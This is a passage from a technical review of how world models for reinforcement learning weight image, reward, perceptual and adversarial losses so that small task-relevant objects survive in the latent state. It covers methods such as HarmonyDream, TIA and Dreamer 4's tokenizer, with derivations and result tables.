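Nair and colleagues expect the method to work less well with changing light or moving distractors, because these also differ between the current frame and the goal. They think a person would probably have to indicate which differences matter. The model also didn't predict any movement when an action sequence hit blocks that weren't part of the goal. Ignoring this movement saves capacity, but a planner using the model wouldn't predict that its actions would knock over something that the goal image shows standing.

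### Learning where to look from the agent's actions

In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) let a world model learn its own mask. They divide each image into an 8 by 8 grid, and a small network uses the previous latent state to predict how much attention each cell should get. The method dims the cells with low attention before the encoder processes the image, and the decoder only has to reconstruct the dimmed image. During training the attention is partly random, so the model learns to handle incomplete views.

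A penalty on total attention encourages the network to hide most of the image. By itself, this would favour hiding everything, since a blank image is easy to reconstruct. So another loss requires the model to infer the agent's action from the change between two consecutive encoded images, which forces it to keep the parts of the image that reveal the action. On Cheetah Run, the network attended to the legs and largely ignored the torso.

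This is nearly the opposite of the action head in policy-shaped prediction, which penalises the encoder for revealing the previous action. Both methods can help because their tests have different distractors. Islam and Huber pick a random background frame at every step, so the background carries no information about the action. In the predictable-background test, the coloured squares strongly predict the previous action, so TaskSense would probably learn to attend to them.

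Over six control tasks with five runs each, TaskSense averaged a return of 490 with distracting backgrounds, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Its average was higher on every task, but both agents failed almost completely at Hopper Hop, and nearly all of the overall gain came from three tasks. Without distractors, TaskSense averaged 708, compared with 777 for DreamerV3. Most of that loss came from Walker Run, where TaskSense returned 474 and DreamerV3 returned 724. Islam and Huber's description of the two as matching on nearly all the standard tasks is too generous given results like this one.

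When they had the decoder reconstruct the full image again, performance fell less than when they removed the randomness or the action-prediction loss. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from filtering the model's input, and less from changing what the decoder reconstructs.

Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat whatever predicts the agent's actions as relevant to the task, and that the two can differ. They differ for the oncoming car, whose movement doesn't reveal what the waiting driver just did. The model also sets its attention from the previous state, before the new image arrives, so it could dim the part of the view where a car suddenly appears.

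### Asking which model improves the policy

All the weights so far depend on the agent's existing responses, actions or goals. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, instead ask which changes to the world model would improve the policy. They work with large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input and train inside a video model.

In the more thorough version of the method, the policy takes one learning step inside the world model. The updated policy then runs on the task in a simulator that stands in for the real world. The program differentiates through the learning step to estimate how a small change to the world model would have changed the updated policy's return, then adjusts the world model to increase that return.

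A version that takes less compute keeps the pixel loss and multiplies it by a weight for each step of a recording. The weight depends on how often the policy visits such states, how much better the action was than the alternatives, and the model's confidence. All pixels in a frame share the same weight, so the weighting can't favour a ball over a wall. It does favour accurate predictions for good actions, in line with the theorem of Nair and colleagues. The weight is negative for worse-than-average actions, so training can make those predictions less accurate by design. The theorem allows large errors there, but not unlimited ones, because the planner would choose a bad plan that looked good enough.

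Across five simulators and two robot policies, the thorough version raised the average success rate by 13.1 percentage points over WMPO, a similar method that trains its world model on ordinary pixel error. Its next-frame pixel error was 17% higher than WMPO's. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the thorough version uses 30 extra simulator runs for each update of the world model. Those runs can also break the loop in which the policy sets the weights and the weights shape the policy. If the model omits something important, the updated policy gets less reward in the simulator, even if the policy had never responded to it before.

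## Charging more for reward errors than for picture errors

The methods so far weight pixels or whole frames. Ma and colleagues weight all pixels equally and give more weight to errors in predicting reward. This pushes the encoder to store whatever helps predict reward, without anyone having to find the relevant object in the picture.

Weighting reward errors more heavily also avoids a problem with Hutson and colleagues' policy-gradient weights, which give little weight to a ball that the latent state leaves out. The reward still depends on the ball, so a model without it keeps making reward errors, and training keeps adjusting the encoder to reduce them.

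### One number against 12,288

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three values per pixel, so it adds 12,288 squared errors to the loss at every time step, while the reward adds one. DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*) models all these values with the same spread, so an error in the reward adds as much to the loss as an equal error in one colour value. In practice, the ratio of image loss to reward loss is smaller than 12,288 to 1, presumably because most colour values are easy to predict. Ma and colleagues measured a ratio of about 100 to 1.

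The earlier grey image with a ball and a changing light shows what a heavier reward loss can do. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when the ball is present and 0 when it isn't, which gives the reward a variance of 0.25. With one latent number, a model that stores the light has an image loss of 1 and a reward loss of 0.25. A model that stores the ball has an image loss of 10.2 and no reward loss. If the reward loss has weight $w_r$, storing the ball is better when

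$$1 + 0.25\,w_r > 10.2,$$

or when $w_r$ is above about 37. A weight of 10 changes nothing, and a weight of 100 is more than enough.

Predicting the reward may require only part of the information the agent needs. If the ball is always present and moves around, this reward never changes, so no weight on the reward loss will make the model store the ball's position. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example. The centre of mass of a simulated humanoid is enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next action may require the position of every limb. The image loss can make the model store this missing detail.

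### The lever that didn't move

Ma and colleagues first tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 in DreamerV2, leaving the other loss weights unchanged. They used three Meta-world tasks, in which a robot arm pulls up a lever, pulls a handle sideways or hammers a screw into a wall. Increasing the reward weight made the agents learn much faster. Of the three values, 100 worked best for the lever and 10 for the handle.

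To find the reason, they saved 250,000 steps of experience from one agent's training on the lever task and trained new models on this fixed data with different reward weights. They gave each model the first 15 frames of a test sequence in which the robot failed to lift the lever, and had it predict the next 35 from the robot's actions alone. With a reward weight of 1, the model wrongly predicted that the lever would move with the arm, and it got the rewards wrong too. With a weight of 100, it predicted both the lever and the rewards correctly. An agent practising in the model with a weight of 1 could learn to wave its arm without gripping the lever.

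Ma and colleagues chose that sequence because the default agent failed in it, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. A broader test using 20,000 short sequences had a similar result. They trained a small network to recover the true positions of the relevant objects from the latent states, and its errors were lower for models with the heavier reward loss.

### Learning from reward alone

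When Ma and colleagues dropped the image loss altogether, DreamerV2 learned poorly and its results varied a lot between runs. The image loss even helps with predicting reward. At a reward weight of 100, the average squared error of reward predictions on new sequences was 0.379 with the image loss and 0.416 without it.

Agents without a decoder also struggled in tests by Ma and colleagues. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, failed to learn a useful policy on some tasks. RePo needed more experience than their method when the background showed natural videos.

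An agent can learn without an image loss if it has enough computation. MuZero learns its model by predicting rewards, values and policies, and plays board games and Atari games very well. But Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues estimate that it needs 80 days of training on one accelerator chip, compared with 10 for DreamerV2. So the main argument for the image loss is that it reduces the computation needed for learning.

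### Deriving the automatic weight

Trying several reward weights for every new task takes a lot of compute. HarmonyDream, the full method of Ma and colleagues, learns three weights during training, for the image loss, the reward loss and the gap between encoded and predicted codes. It learns a positive number $\sigma$ for each loss $L$ and multiplies the loss by $1/\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ changes more smoothly than $L$, which jumps from one batch of data to the next, the weights are steadier than if each loss were divided by its current value.

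The simplest version minimises

$$\frac{L}{\sigma} + \ln \sigma.$$

The logarithm keeps the model from reducing the loss just by making $\sigma$ very large. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sigma = L$, so the weight is $1/L$ and every weighted loss equals 1. A reward loss of 0.01, for example, gets a weight of 100. The weight keeps growing as the model learns to predict reward, and in a test with a simulated four-legged robot it grew so large that the loss for predicting the next code diverged.

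The final version therefore adds 1 inside the logarithm:

$$\frac{L}{\sigma} + \ln(1 + \sigma).$$

The derivative is now zero when

$$-\frac{L}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{1+\sigma} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2 - L\sigma - L = 0.$$

The positive solution is

$$\sigma = \frac{L + \sqrt{L^2 + 4L}}{2}.$$

For $L = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.200, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.105 and the weight about 9.5 instead of 100.

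| Loss $L$ | Weight in the simple version | Weight in the final version | Final weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.01 |

Large weighted losses end up close to 1, but small ones stay small because the weight grows only like $1/\sqrt{L}$ as $L$ approaches zero. If the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the final version gives the reward loss about 62 times the weight of the image loss.

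The learned weights agree with the manual test in one way, with a higher reward weight for the lever than for the handle. HarmonyDream also beat the best manual weight on most of the tasks where Ma and colleagues compared them. But it can also change the balance between the image loss and the penalty on information, so its gains are harder to attribute to the reward than those in the manual test.

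Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reuse the final formula in *Mixture-of-World Models*, where a single agent learns 26 Atari games. They learn one $\sigma$ for each game, which keeps games with large losses from dominating training. Within a game, the image and reward losses have equal, fixed weights, so their experiments don't test whether reward errors should count for more than image errors.

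### Where HarmonyDream helped

Ma and colleagues added HarmonyDream to DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 and tested it on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base agent | Change with HarmonyDream |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-world, two hard tasks | DreamerV2 | From no useful policy to over 75% and over 90% success |
| RLBench, two tasks | DreamerV2 | Success up by 28 and 50 percentage points |
| DeepMind Control with random colours and textures | DreamerV2 | Much higher returns on three tasks |
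| Atari, about two hours of play per game | DreamerV3 | Average score up from 108% to 136.5% of a human's |
| Minecraft, hunting a cow | DreamerV3 | Large gain |
| Standard DeepMind Control | DreamerV2 | Clear gain on one of four tasks |
| Crafter, a simple survival game | DreamerV3 | Marginal gain |

HarmonyDream helped most when the relevant objects were small or the picture contained a lot of irrelevant variation. It didn't reduce performance on the last two benchmarks, which have clean pictures with prominent objects, where an ordinary image loss already captures most of what matters.

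About half of the 28.5-point gain in the average across 26 Atari games comes from Gopher, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043. The median also rose, from 42% to 67% of the human score, so the benefit was not limited to Gopher. Scores fell noticeably in a few games, including Frostbite, which dropped from 939 to 679.

### What happens without reward gradients

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues seem to have found almost the opposite about reward. On 55 Atari games, they stopped either the reward loss or the image loss from shaping DreamerV2's latent state, though the reward predictor and the decoder could both still learn from that state. The score below is the agent's share of the human world record, capped at 1 and averaged over the games.

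| Loss blocked from shaping the latent state | Score | Games better | Games worse | Games within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Reward | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Image | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reached a similar conclusion in the 14-task DreamerV3 experiment described earlier.

These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. The ablations reduced the reward's weight from its normal value to zero. If the normal value is too small to have much effect, setting it to zero should make little difference, and a weight of 100 might still help a lot. Both groups also found that Dreamer does badly without the image loss.

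The experiments also differ in their tasks and amount of training. The DreamerV2 ablation ran for 200 million frames per game, 500 times as many as HarmonyDream's Atari test. A heavier reward loss may mostly speed up learning that a long run would achieve anyway. A test with a weight of 100 over 200 million frames would help settle this, but neither group reports one.

Even long training may not be enough for a very small object. DreamerV2 did worse than competing agents at Video Pinball, and Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues suspect that the image loss did little to make the model store the ball, which covers a single pixel. DreamerV3 predicts reward differently, which makes the reward loss larger, but Ma and colleagues still found that loss to be about a hundredth of the image loss on RLBench. HarmonyDream improved DreamerV3 there too.

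Blocking the reward loss improved performance on 15 games, so Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that a latent state not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Ma and colleagues tested their agents only on the tasks that supplied the rewards, so their results can't rule this out. An agent later given a different task might miss details that the old reward never required.

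### Two models that split the picture

Fu and colleagues reject balancing the two losses because, they write, a weighted sum of such losses doesn't produce task-relevant features. They cite an experiment with Dreamer on Cheetah Run in which halving or doubling the size of the world model made little difference when the background was plain. When driving videos played behind the cheetah, performance was much worse and improved with model size.

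This is good evidence that the background uses up capacity. But the experiment varied the model's size, not the weight of the reward loss, so it doesn't test their claim about weighting. The later results of Ma and colleagues show that changing the weight can help a lot. The claim is more plausible if it means that weighting won't remove irrelevant features. In the grey image, a model with two latent numbers stores both the ball and the light at any positive weight.

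Their own method, TIA, tries to separate the two kinds of features. It trains a task model and a distractor model, each with half the parameters of an ordinary Dreamer model. Both draw a picture, and a learned mask $M$, with values between 0 and 1, combines them:

$$\hat{x}_i = M_i\,\hat{x}^{\text{task}}_i + (1 - M_i)\,\hat{x}^{\text{distractor}}_i.$$

The image loss applies to the combined picture. Where $M_i$ is close to zero, an error in pixel $i$ barely affects the task model's picture, so the mask works somewhat like a learned weight map.

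Reward determines which parts of the picture each model should reconstruct. The task model must predict reward. A separate small network is trained to predict reward from the distractor model's state, and the distractor model is trained to make that prediction fail. An extra loss encourages the distractor model to reconstruct the whole picture by itself, so that its state isn't left empty. The policy uses only the task model's state.

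Fu and colleagues compared TIA with Dreamer on tasks with driving videos in the background, using five runs per task. The table shows the average returns and their spread.

| Task | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 ± 162 | 596 ± 234 |
| Walker Run | 520 ± 84 | 625 ± 65 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 ± 97 | 557 ± 168 |

TIA had the higher average on all three, though only the hopper result is statistically significant at the 5% level. When the background was random noise instead of video, Dreamer did about as well as TIA. This fits the earlier finding that distractors do the most harm when the model can learn to predict them.

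### When one model draws everything

Fu and colleagues saw the division of labour fail in two ways. If the task model reconstructs the whole image, TIA behaves like an ordinary Dreamer with a smaller model. If the distractor model reconstructs the whole image, the policy gets no useful information and acts almost at random. Its rewards then look random too, so training can't use them to identify which features to remove from the distractor model, and the failure persists.

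To prevent this, Fu and colleagues adjusted two weights by hand. On the control tasks, they set the weight on the loss that removes reward information from the distractor model to 20,000 or 30,000. The weight on errors in the distractor model's own picture ranged from 0.25 to 2.5, depending on the task. This tuning is awkward because the method is meant to discover relevance by itself.

Later work suggests tuning isn't always enough. Kim and colleagues report that one model can store all the information even with the best settings. *AD3* (2024) adds that the two models can swap roles, particularly when the distractor is a shifted copy of the agent. The extra loss on the distractor model's picture assumes that relevant things fill only a small part of the image. If the agent and its copy are equally large, that loss can make the distractor model represent the real agent as well.

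### Equal losses and equal importance

Fu and colleagues chose the weight of 20,000 or 30,000 so that the reward term would match the image loss in size. HarmonyDream's simple version also makes its losses equal in size. Equal size is a convention about scale. Substituting $\sigma = L$ into the simple formula gives $1 + \ln L$, so the model in effect minimises the sum of the logarithms of its losses. A 10% cut in the reward loss then counts exactly as much as a 10% cut in the image loss, even if one would help the agent more than the other.

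Doubling the width and height of the camera image roughly quadruples the image loss, although the task is the same. With fixed weights, this would reduce the reward loss to about a quarter of its former relative influence, but automatic weights largely correct for it.

But other reasonable conventions give very different answers. In uncertainty weighting, a method that Ma and colleagues tested for comparison, the model estimates how noisy each kind of output is. For the image loss, it minimises

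$$\frac{L}{\sigma} + 12{,}288 \ln \sigma,$$

because each of the 12,288 colour values counts as a separate measurement. The best $\sigma$ is $L/12{,}288$, so the weighted image loss is 12,288, while the weighted reward loss is 1. One convention treats the picture as a single item and the other treats it as 12,288 items. HarmonyDream did better on the three tasks where Ma and colleagues compared them, which is a practical reason to prefer it. It doesn't follow that a picture and a reward are equally important.

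HarmonyDream's final version also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the task unchanged, but if the predictions scale in the same way, a squared-error loss of 0.01 becomes 1, and the weighted loss rises from 0.095 to 0.62. The simple version would keep the weighted loss at 1 in both cases. The added constant makes training more stable but restores some of the scale dependence that the method was meant to remove.

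### Rare rewards and wrong rewards

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 once in every 1,000 steps. A model that always predicts 0.001 has an average squared error of about 0.001, even though it has learned nothing about what causes the reward. HarmonyDream would give this loss a weight of about 31, which strengthens the training signal for learning the cause.

No weight on the reward loss can help before the first reward arrives, because a model that always predicts zero has a loss of zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. Until then, the model can learn about the object that will matter only from the image loss. The automatic weight also keeps rising as the reward loss approaches zero, so the first reward could cause a very large and possibly disruptive update.

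The evidence for HarmonyDream comes partly from tasks with unusually informative rewards. In the RLBench button-pressing task, Ma and colleagues based the reward on the gripper's distance from the button and how far the button had moved. This reward identifies the relevant objects almost as clearly as a mask would. The Minecraft task also used a hand-designed reward with frequent feedback. Fu and colleagues expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very rare. TIA and other methods failed on the cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, which Kim and colleagues' agent learned using masks.

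Random reward errors do limited harm to HarmonyDream's weights because the model can't predict them, so the reward loss stays high and its weight stays low. A consistently wrong reward is more dangerous. In the grey image, suppose a faulty sensor gives reward for bright light instead of for the ball. With one latent number, raising the reward weight pushes the model further toward storing the light, and the reward loss falls to zero just as it would with a working sensor. With two latent numbers, the image loss still makes the model store the ball, so the agent could use it once someone repaired the sensor.

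## Judging pictures by learned features or by an adversary

Giving the reward loss more weight can favour an object only if the reward depends on that object. A perceptual loss doesn't need a reward, because it compares images using a network already trained on other pictures. An adversarial loss uses a second network, trained alongside the model to tell the model's images from real ones. Neither loss needs anyone to mark which objects matter for the task.

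Both methods are motivated by the fact that squared error is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Suppose a wall has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and a model draws them one pixel too far to the right. A person would hardly see a difference, but every pixel is wrong by 1, the largest possible error. Squared error favours a flat grey patch over these shifted stripes, because each grey pixel is wrong by only 0.5, which makes the squared error a quarter as large.

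### The LPIPS distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced a widely used alternative called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). A program passes both images through a network that classifies photographs, such as VGG, and records the network's internal features at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of features, one per channel, and the program rescales this list to length 1. If $y_{l,p}$ is the rescaled list at position $p$ of layer $l$ for the real image, and $\hat{y}_{l,p}$ is the list for the decoded image, the distance is

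$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \left\lVert c_l \odot (y_{l,p} - \hat{y}_{l,p}) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer, $c_l$ contains a weight for each channel, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel.

Two parts of this formula can help small or faint objects. First, VGG halves the width and height of its grid from each of the five layers used to the next, so for a 64 by 64 pixel image the grids shrink from 64 by 64 positions to 4 by 4. The four-pixel ball covers 0.1% of the image, but it can change at least one of the 16 positions in the last grid, or about 6% of that layer.

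Second, rescaling each list to length 1 removes the overall strength of the features, so a faint edge can count nearly as much as a bold one. A change in the room's light mostly affects that strength. In the earlier example, squared error made the model store the light instead of the ball. A perceptual loss would probably favour the ball without any weight map.

However, this works only if the network has features that respond to the ball. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that measures based on trained networks become unreliable for images unlike the training images. A white square in an Atari game looks very different from a photograph.

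### Whose judgments LPIPS contains

The features usually come from a network trained to predict the labels people gave ImageNet photographs. The channel weights come from the judgments of a second group of people, whom Zhang and colleagues recruited online. For each judgment, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Each judgment took about three seconds, and the dataset contains about 484,000 of them.

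Before any fitting to people's choices, the features of three classification networks agreed with those choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. Squared error agreed 63.2% of the time, people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The features therefore close about a third to a half of the gap between squared error and human agreement.

Fitting the channel weights to the human choices made less difference. For VGG, this adjusts 1,472 weights and leaves the network unchanged. On images from real programs for tasks such as sharpening and colouring, fitting raised the three networks' agreement with the human choices by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. So the network's original training mostly determines which differences count in LPIPS. That training may not need labels, since networks trained on unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles, did about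 as well. Networks with random weights did much worse.

Neither group of people was thinking about what a robot needs. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to make people compare low-level appearance instead of meaning. They also compared various networks' agreement with people to their performance on two standard vision tasks. Agreement had a correlation of 0.64 with performance at classifying images, but only 0.36 with performance at detecting objects, which includes locating them. This is a mild reason for caution about using such features to train an agent that has to locate objects, such as a ball it must catch.

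### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. It trains on a mixture of real and decoded images to minimise

$$-\log D(x) - \log\left(1 - D(\hat{x})\right),$$

while the decoder trains to minimise $-\log D(\hat{x})$, which is small when the discriminator takes the decoded image for a real one. If real images like $x$ occur with frequency $p(x)$ and decoded ones with frequency $q(x)$, the best possible discriminator outputs

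$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

Nobody has to specify what matters in an image, because anything that distinguishes decoded images from real ones can raise the decoder's loss, even if it covers only a few pixels.

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) combined an adversary with learned features in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. Their VAE-GAN measures reconstruction error in the discriminator's internal features instead of in pixels, so the error measure changes as the discriminator learns.

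VQGAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2021) describe in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, turns an image into a grid of discrete codes. It trains with a perceptual reconstruction loss plus $\lambda$ times an adversarial loss, and sets $\lambda$ automatically:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \nabla_L \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_L \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \rVert + 10^{-6}}.$$

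The symbol $\nabla_L$ means the gradient with respect to the decoder's last layer. If the reconstruction gradient has size 0.02 and the adversarial gradient has size 0.5, then $\lambda$ is 0.04, and multiplying the adversarial gradient by $\lambda$ makes it the same size as the reconstruction gradient.

Equal gradients, like the equal losses in HarmonyDream's simple version, are a convention about scale and don't measure importance. The rule can also amplify a weak signal. When the discriminator provides little information about how to improve an image, its gradient is small, so $\lambda$ rises until the weighted adversarial gradient is as large as before.

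### Restored ears and missing people

In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015) trained a network to predict the next view of a rotating computer-generated head. The network left out the ears when trained with squared error alone, but included them when an adversarial loss was added. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, who show these images in their textbook, explain that ears differ little in brightness from the skin beside them but have a recognisable shape and a consistent position, so a discriminator can easily learn to detect them.

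This is a clear example of a loss that recovers something squared error misses. But since every head in the data has ears, the decoder can draw them given only the direction the head is facing. The latent state may therefore contain no more information than before, and an agent that acts on it may gain nothing from the better picture.

Four years later, however, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* that a GAN, an image generator trained against a discriminator, tended to leave people, cars and fences out of its pictures of churches. They used a segmentation network to compare the objects in real photographs with those in generated images. When they tried to make the generator reproduce particular photographs, it produced the scene without the person or the fence.

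The formula for the best discriminator helps explain both results. Suppose 10% of real church photographs contain people, and a generator never draws people but is otherwise perfect. For a picture without people, the discriminator's output is 0.9 divided by 1.9, or about 0.47, which is barely below the 0.5 it would give for a perfect generator. A head without ears never occurs in the real data, so the discriminator's output for it is 0. The penalty is therefore large for omitting something that is always present and small for omitting something that appears occasionally, such as a pedestrian on a quiet road.

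A world model with a decoder has some protection against omitting objects, because its reconstruction loss penalises it for leaving a person out of a particular scene. Bau and colleagues' generators had no such loss, because they made pictures from random numbers.

### Small text and faces in newer systems

Image generators have improved a lot since 2019, but many still work on a compressed version of the image produced by a separately trained network called a tokenizer. Wu and colleagues tested whether small details survive this compression. They passed 6,000 images containing text through each tokenizer and checked whether a text-recognition program could still read the words it had read correctly in the originals. They also used a face-recognition network to compare 17,700 faces before and after compression.

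The table shows results for 256 by 256 pixel images. The first row sets an upper limit, using images that were only shrunk to this size. Lower is better for LPIPS distance, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Tokenizer | LPIPS distance | All words read | Small words read | Similarity of small faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (shrunk only) | 0.06 | 93.0% | 86.1% | 0.85 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.11 | 75.9% | 50.7% | 0.52 |
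| VA-VAE | 0.16 | 37.0% | 6.9% | 0.22 |
| UniTok | 0.20 | 44.6% | 13.5% | 0.15 |
| VQGAN | 0.36 | 1.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

VQGAN trains with both a perceptual and an adversarial loss yet loses almost all the text, so these losses don't guarantee that small details survive. The ranking by LPIPS also differs from the ranking by legibility, since VA-VAE has a better LPIPS distance than UniTok but preserves fewer words. For small faces, the two rankings agree. Wu and colleagues suggest that small objects have little influence on features that describe the whole image.

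Capacity seems to matter more. Wu and colleagues trained VQGAN-type tokenizers with two grid sizes. Using four times as many codes per image raised the share of words read from 3.0% to 26.0%. Adding 230,000 text-rich images to the smaller version's training data raised its share only to 3.9%. This fits the earlier argument that no choice of loss can make a narrow latent state store everything, though a loss aimed directly at text might have used the small grid better.

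*InsightTok* (2026) presents a discrete tokenizer designed to preserve text and faces. The tokenizer beats earlier discrete ones on every text and face measure in this benchmark, which seems to show the benefit of choosing targets deliberately. But its designers had to decide that text and faces were important, just as a person using masks has to decide which objects to mark.

### What current world models train on

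Dreamer 4's tokenizer minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}},$$

where the first term is the mean squared error. Hafner and colleagues divide each loss by a running estimate of its typical size, so the perceptual part makes up about a sixth of the total. They use no adversarial loss. Instead, they hide a random share of the image patches from the encoder during training, up to 90%, and train the tokenizer to fill them in. They found that this made objects and scenery in the generated videos more spatially consistent.

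A person playing Minecraft inside the resulting world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Its main visible weakness is that the small pictures of items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, and the player needs them to know what can be crafted. The tokenizer may cause the unclear pictures, but the dynamics model could also cause the changes from one frame to the next.

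OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4, also avoids adversarial losses. According to *OpenDreamer* (2026), an account of the project by the software company Noqta, the developers preferred masking because it produces codes that the dynamics model can predict more easily. So ease of prediction can matter as much as picture quality when choosing a loss.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which presents a family of world models for robots and vehicles, describes a tokenizer that first trains on absolute pixel error and a perceptual loss based on VGG. Later training adds a loss on optical flow to make motion smooth and a loss on correlations between features to make images sharper. A final stage uses an adversarial loss to improve detail.

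Wu and colleagues tested Cosmos tokenizers on video with a short side of 256 pixels. The version that shrinks width and height by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4 preserved 45.4% of all words and 5.8% of small ones. The version with twice as much compression in each dimension preserved 18.6% and 0.45%. Step-Video, a different tokenizer with the same higher compression, preserved 53.7% and 17.4%, so design and training matter as well as compression.

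Many developers don't choose these losses because they use a tokenizer that has already been trained. The humanoid robot model in *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (2025) builds on the video generator Wan2.2 and reuses its tokenizer, which turns a clip of 21 frames into six 16 by 16 grids. The tokenizer's developers decided which details it would keep before anyone had given the robot a task.

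### Does a perceptual loss help an agent act?

There is little evidence on how much an LPIPS loss contributes to an agent's success. Hafner and colleagues compare 13 versions of Dreamer 4's world model, which differ in the dynamics model and the number of tokens. All 13 keep the LPIPS term, so its contribution to the agent's success is unknown.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI systems carry out four research projects with little human help. One project tried to test a perceptual loss directly by replacing Dreamer's pixel loss with a distance between features from a model trained on images and text. The test failed because the AI systems gave the agent false rewards of zero and a programming error stopped the perceptual loss from training the decoder. The baseline performed 95% below its usual level, so the results don't show whether perceptual losses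 help.

A comment from a researcher whose earlier paper had helped inspire the project is more informative. The researcher had already tried the idea and told Trehan and Chopra that, compared with reconstruction, "perceptual losses can fail to capture fine-grained information for control". This is one person's recollection, without numbers, but the researcher has experience training such models. The comment also concerns replacing the pixel loss, whereas Dreamer 4 keeps that loss and adds a smaller perceptual term.

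*RepWAM* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It varied only the visual tokenizer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicts both video and robot actions. The paper concludes that a latent space trained solely for appearance makes it harder for the model to follow instructions and to connect motor commands with what is in the scene. This supports using learned features that reflect what things are, but it doesn't show that adding LPIPS is enough, because LPIPS also measures appearance.

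*Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss to DreamerV3 that penalizes errors in predicting how an image's embedding changes over time. The embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from the image. LPIPS compares two versions of the same frame, whereas this loss depends on what happens next. A ball that is hard to see in one frame may therefore matter more, because its movement affects later embeddings.

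Ikram and colleagues report that this auxiliary loss improves both the world model and the agent on Atari games and on control tasks with visual distractions, and that it makes learning more stable and reduces the experience needed. These results are more relevant to control than picture-quality scores. But the loss can't help with a ball that the embedding leaves out, a weakness it shares with measuring motion in a compressed representation.

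Optimising a perceptual measure also tends to improve that measure more than anything else. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes a robot world model trained further with image-similarity scores as rewards. With LPIPS as the only reward, the model had the best LPIPS distance but the lowest score on SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Only when the reward combined LPIPS, SSIM and a score based on squared error did the model do well on all three for both the external and wrist cameras. All three measures compare images, so even the combination might miss an error that makes the robot drop something.

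### A plausible ball in the wrong place

Learned measures tolerate small shifts in position, which makes them attractive for textures like stripes or grass, where a one-pixel error rarely matters. The same tolerance can be harmful when an agent is trying to hit a ball, because the ball's position is the most important thing in the picture.

Suppose again that a ball covers four pixels, changes each of them by 1, and is equally likely to land in any of ten places. The table shows the expected squared error of three predictions and whether each could pass for a real frame.

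| Prediction | Expected squared error | Could be a real frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ten faint balls, each at a tenth of full brightness | 3.6 | No |
| No ball | 4.0 | No |
| One full ball in one of the places | 7.2 | Yes |

Squared error alone is lowest for the ten faint balls. If an adversarial loss adds a penalty of more than 3.6 for pictures that couldn't be real, the best prediction becomes a single sharp ball, which is in the wrong place nine times out of ten. A sharp prediction can be useful if the model produces many possible futures and puts the ball in each place equally often. But an agent that sees only one of these futures would be misled by how definite it looks.

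A similar problem can occur when nothing about the scene is uncertain. Suppose the ball is visible in the encoder's input, but the latent state has no room for its position. With squared error, the ball is faint or missing from the decoded image, so a researcher can see that something is wrong, as with the lost ping-pong ball. With a strong adversarial loss, the decoder may draw a convincing ball in the wrong place, and the researcher would have to compare the image with the original to notice the error.

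LPIPS is less vulnerable to this than a discriminator that sees one image at a time, because it compares the decoded image with the real one position by position. A ball on the wrong side of the picture changes the features in both places. But each position in VGG's last grid corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, so the features there may change little if the ball moves by two pixels. The features in finer layers do change, but the ball takes up a much smaller share of the average in those layers. Keeping a pixel loss alongside LPIPS, as Dreamer 4 does, also helps because it too compares the images position by position.

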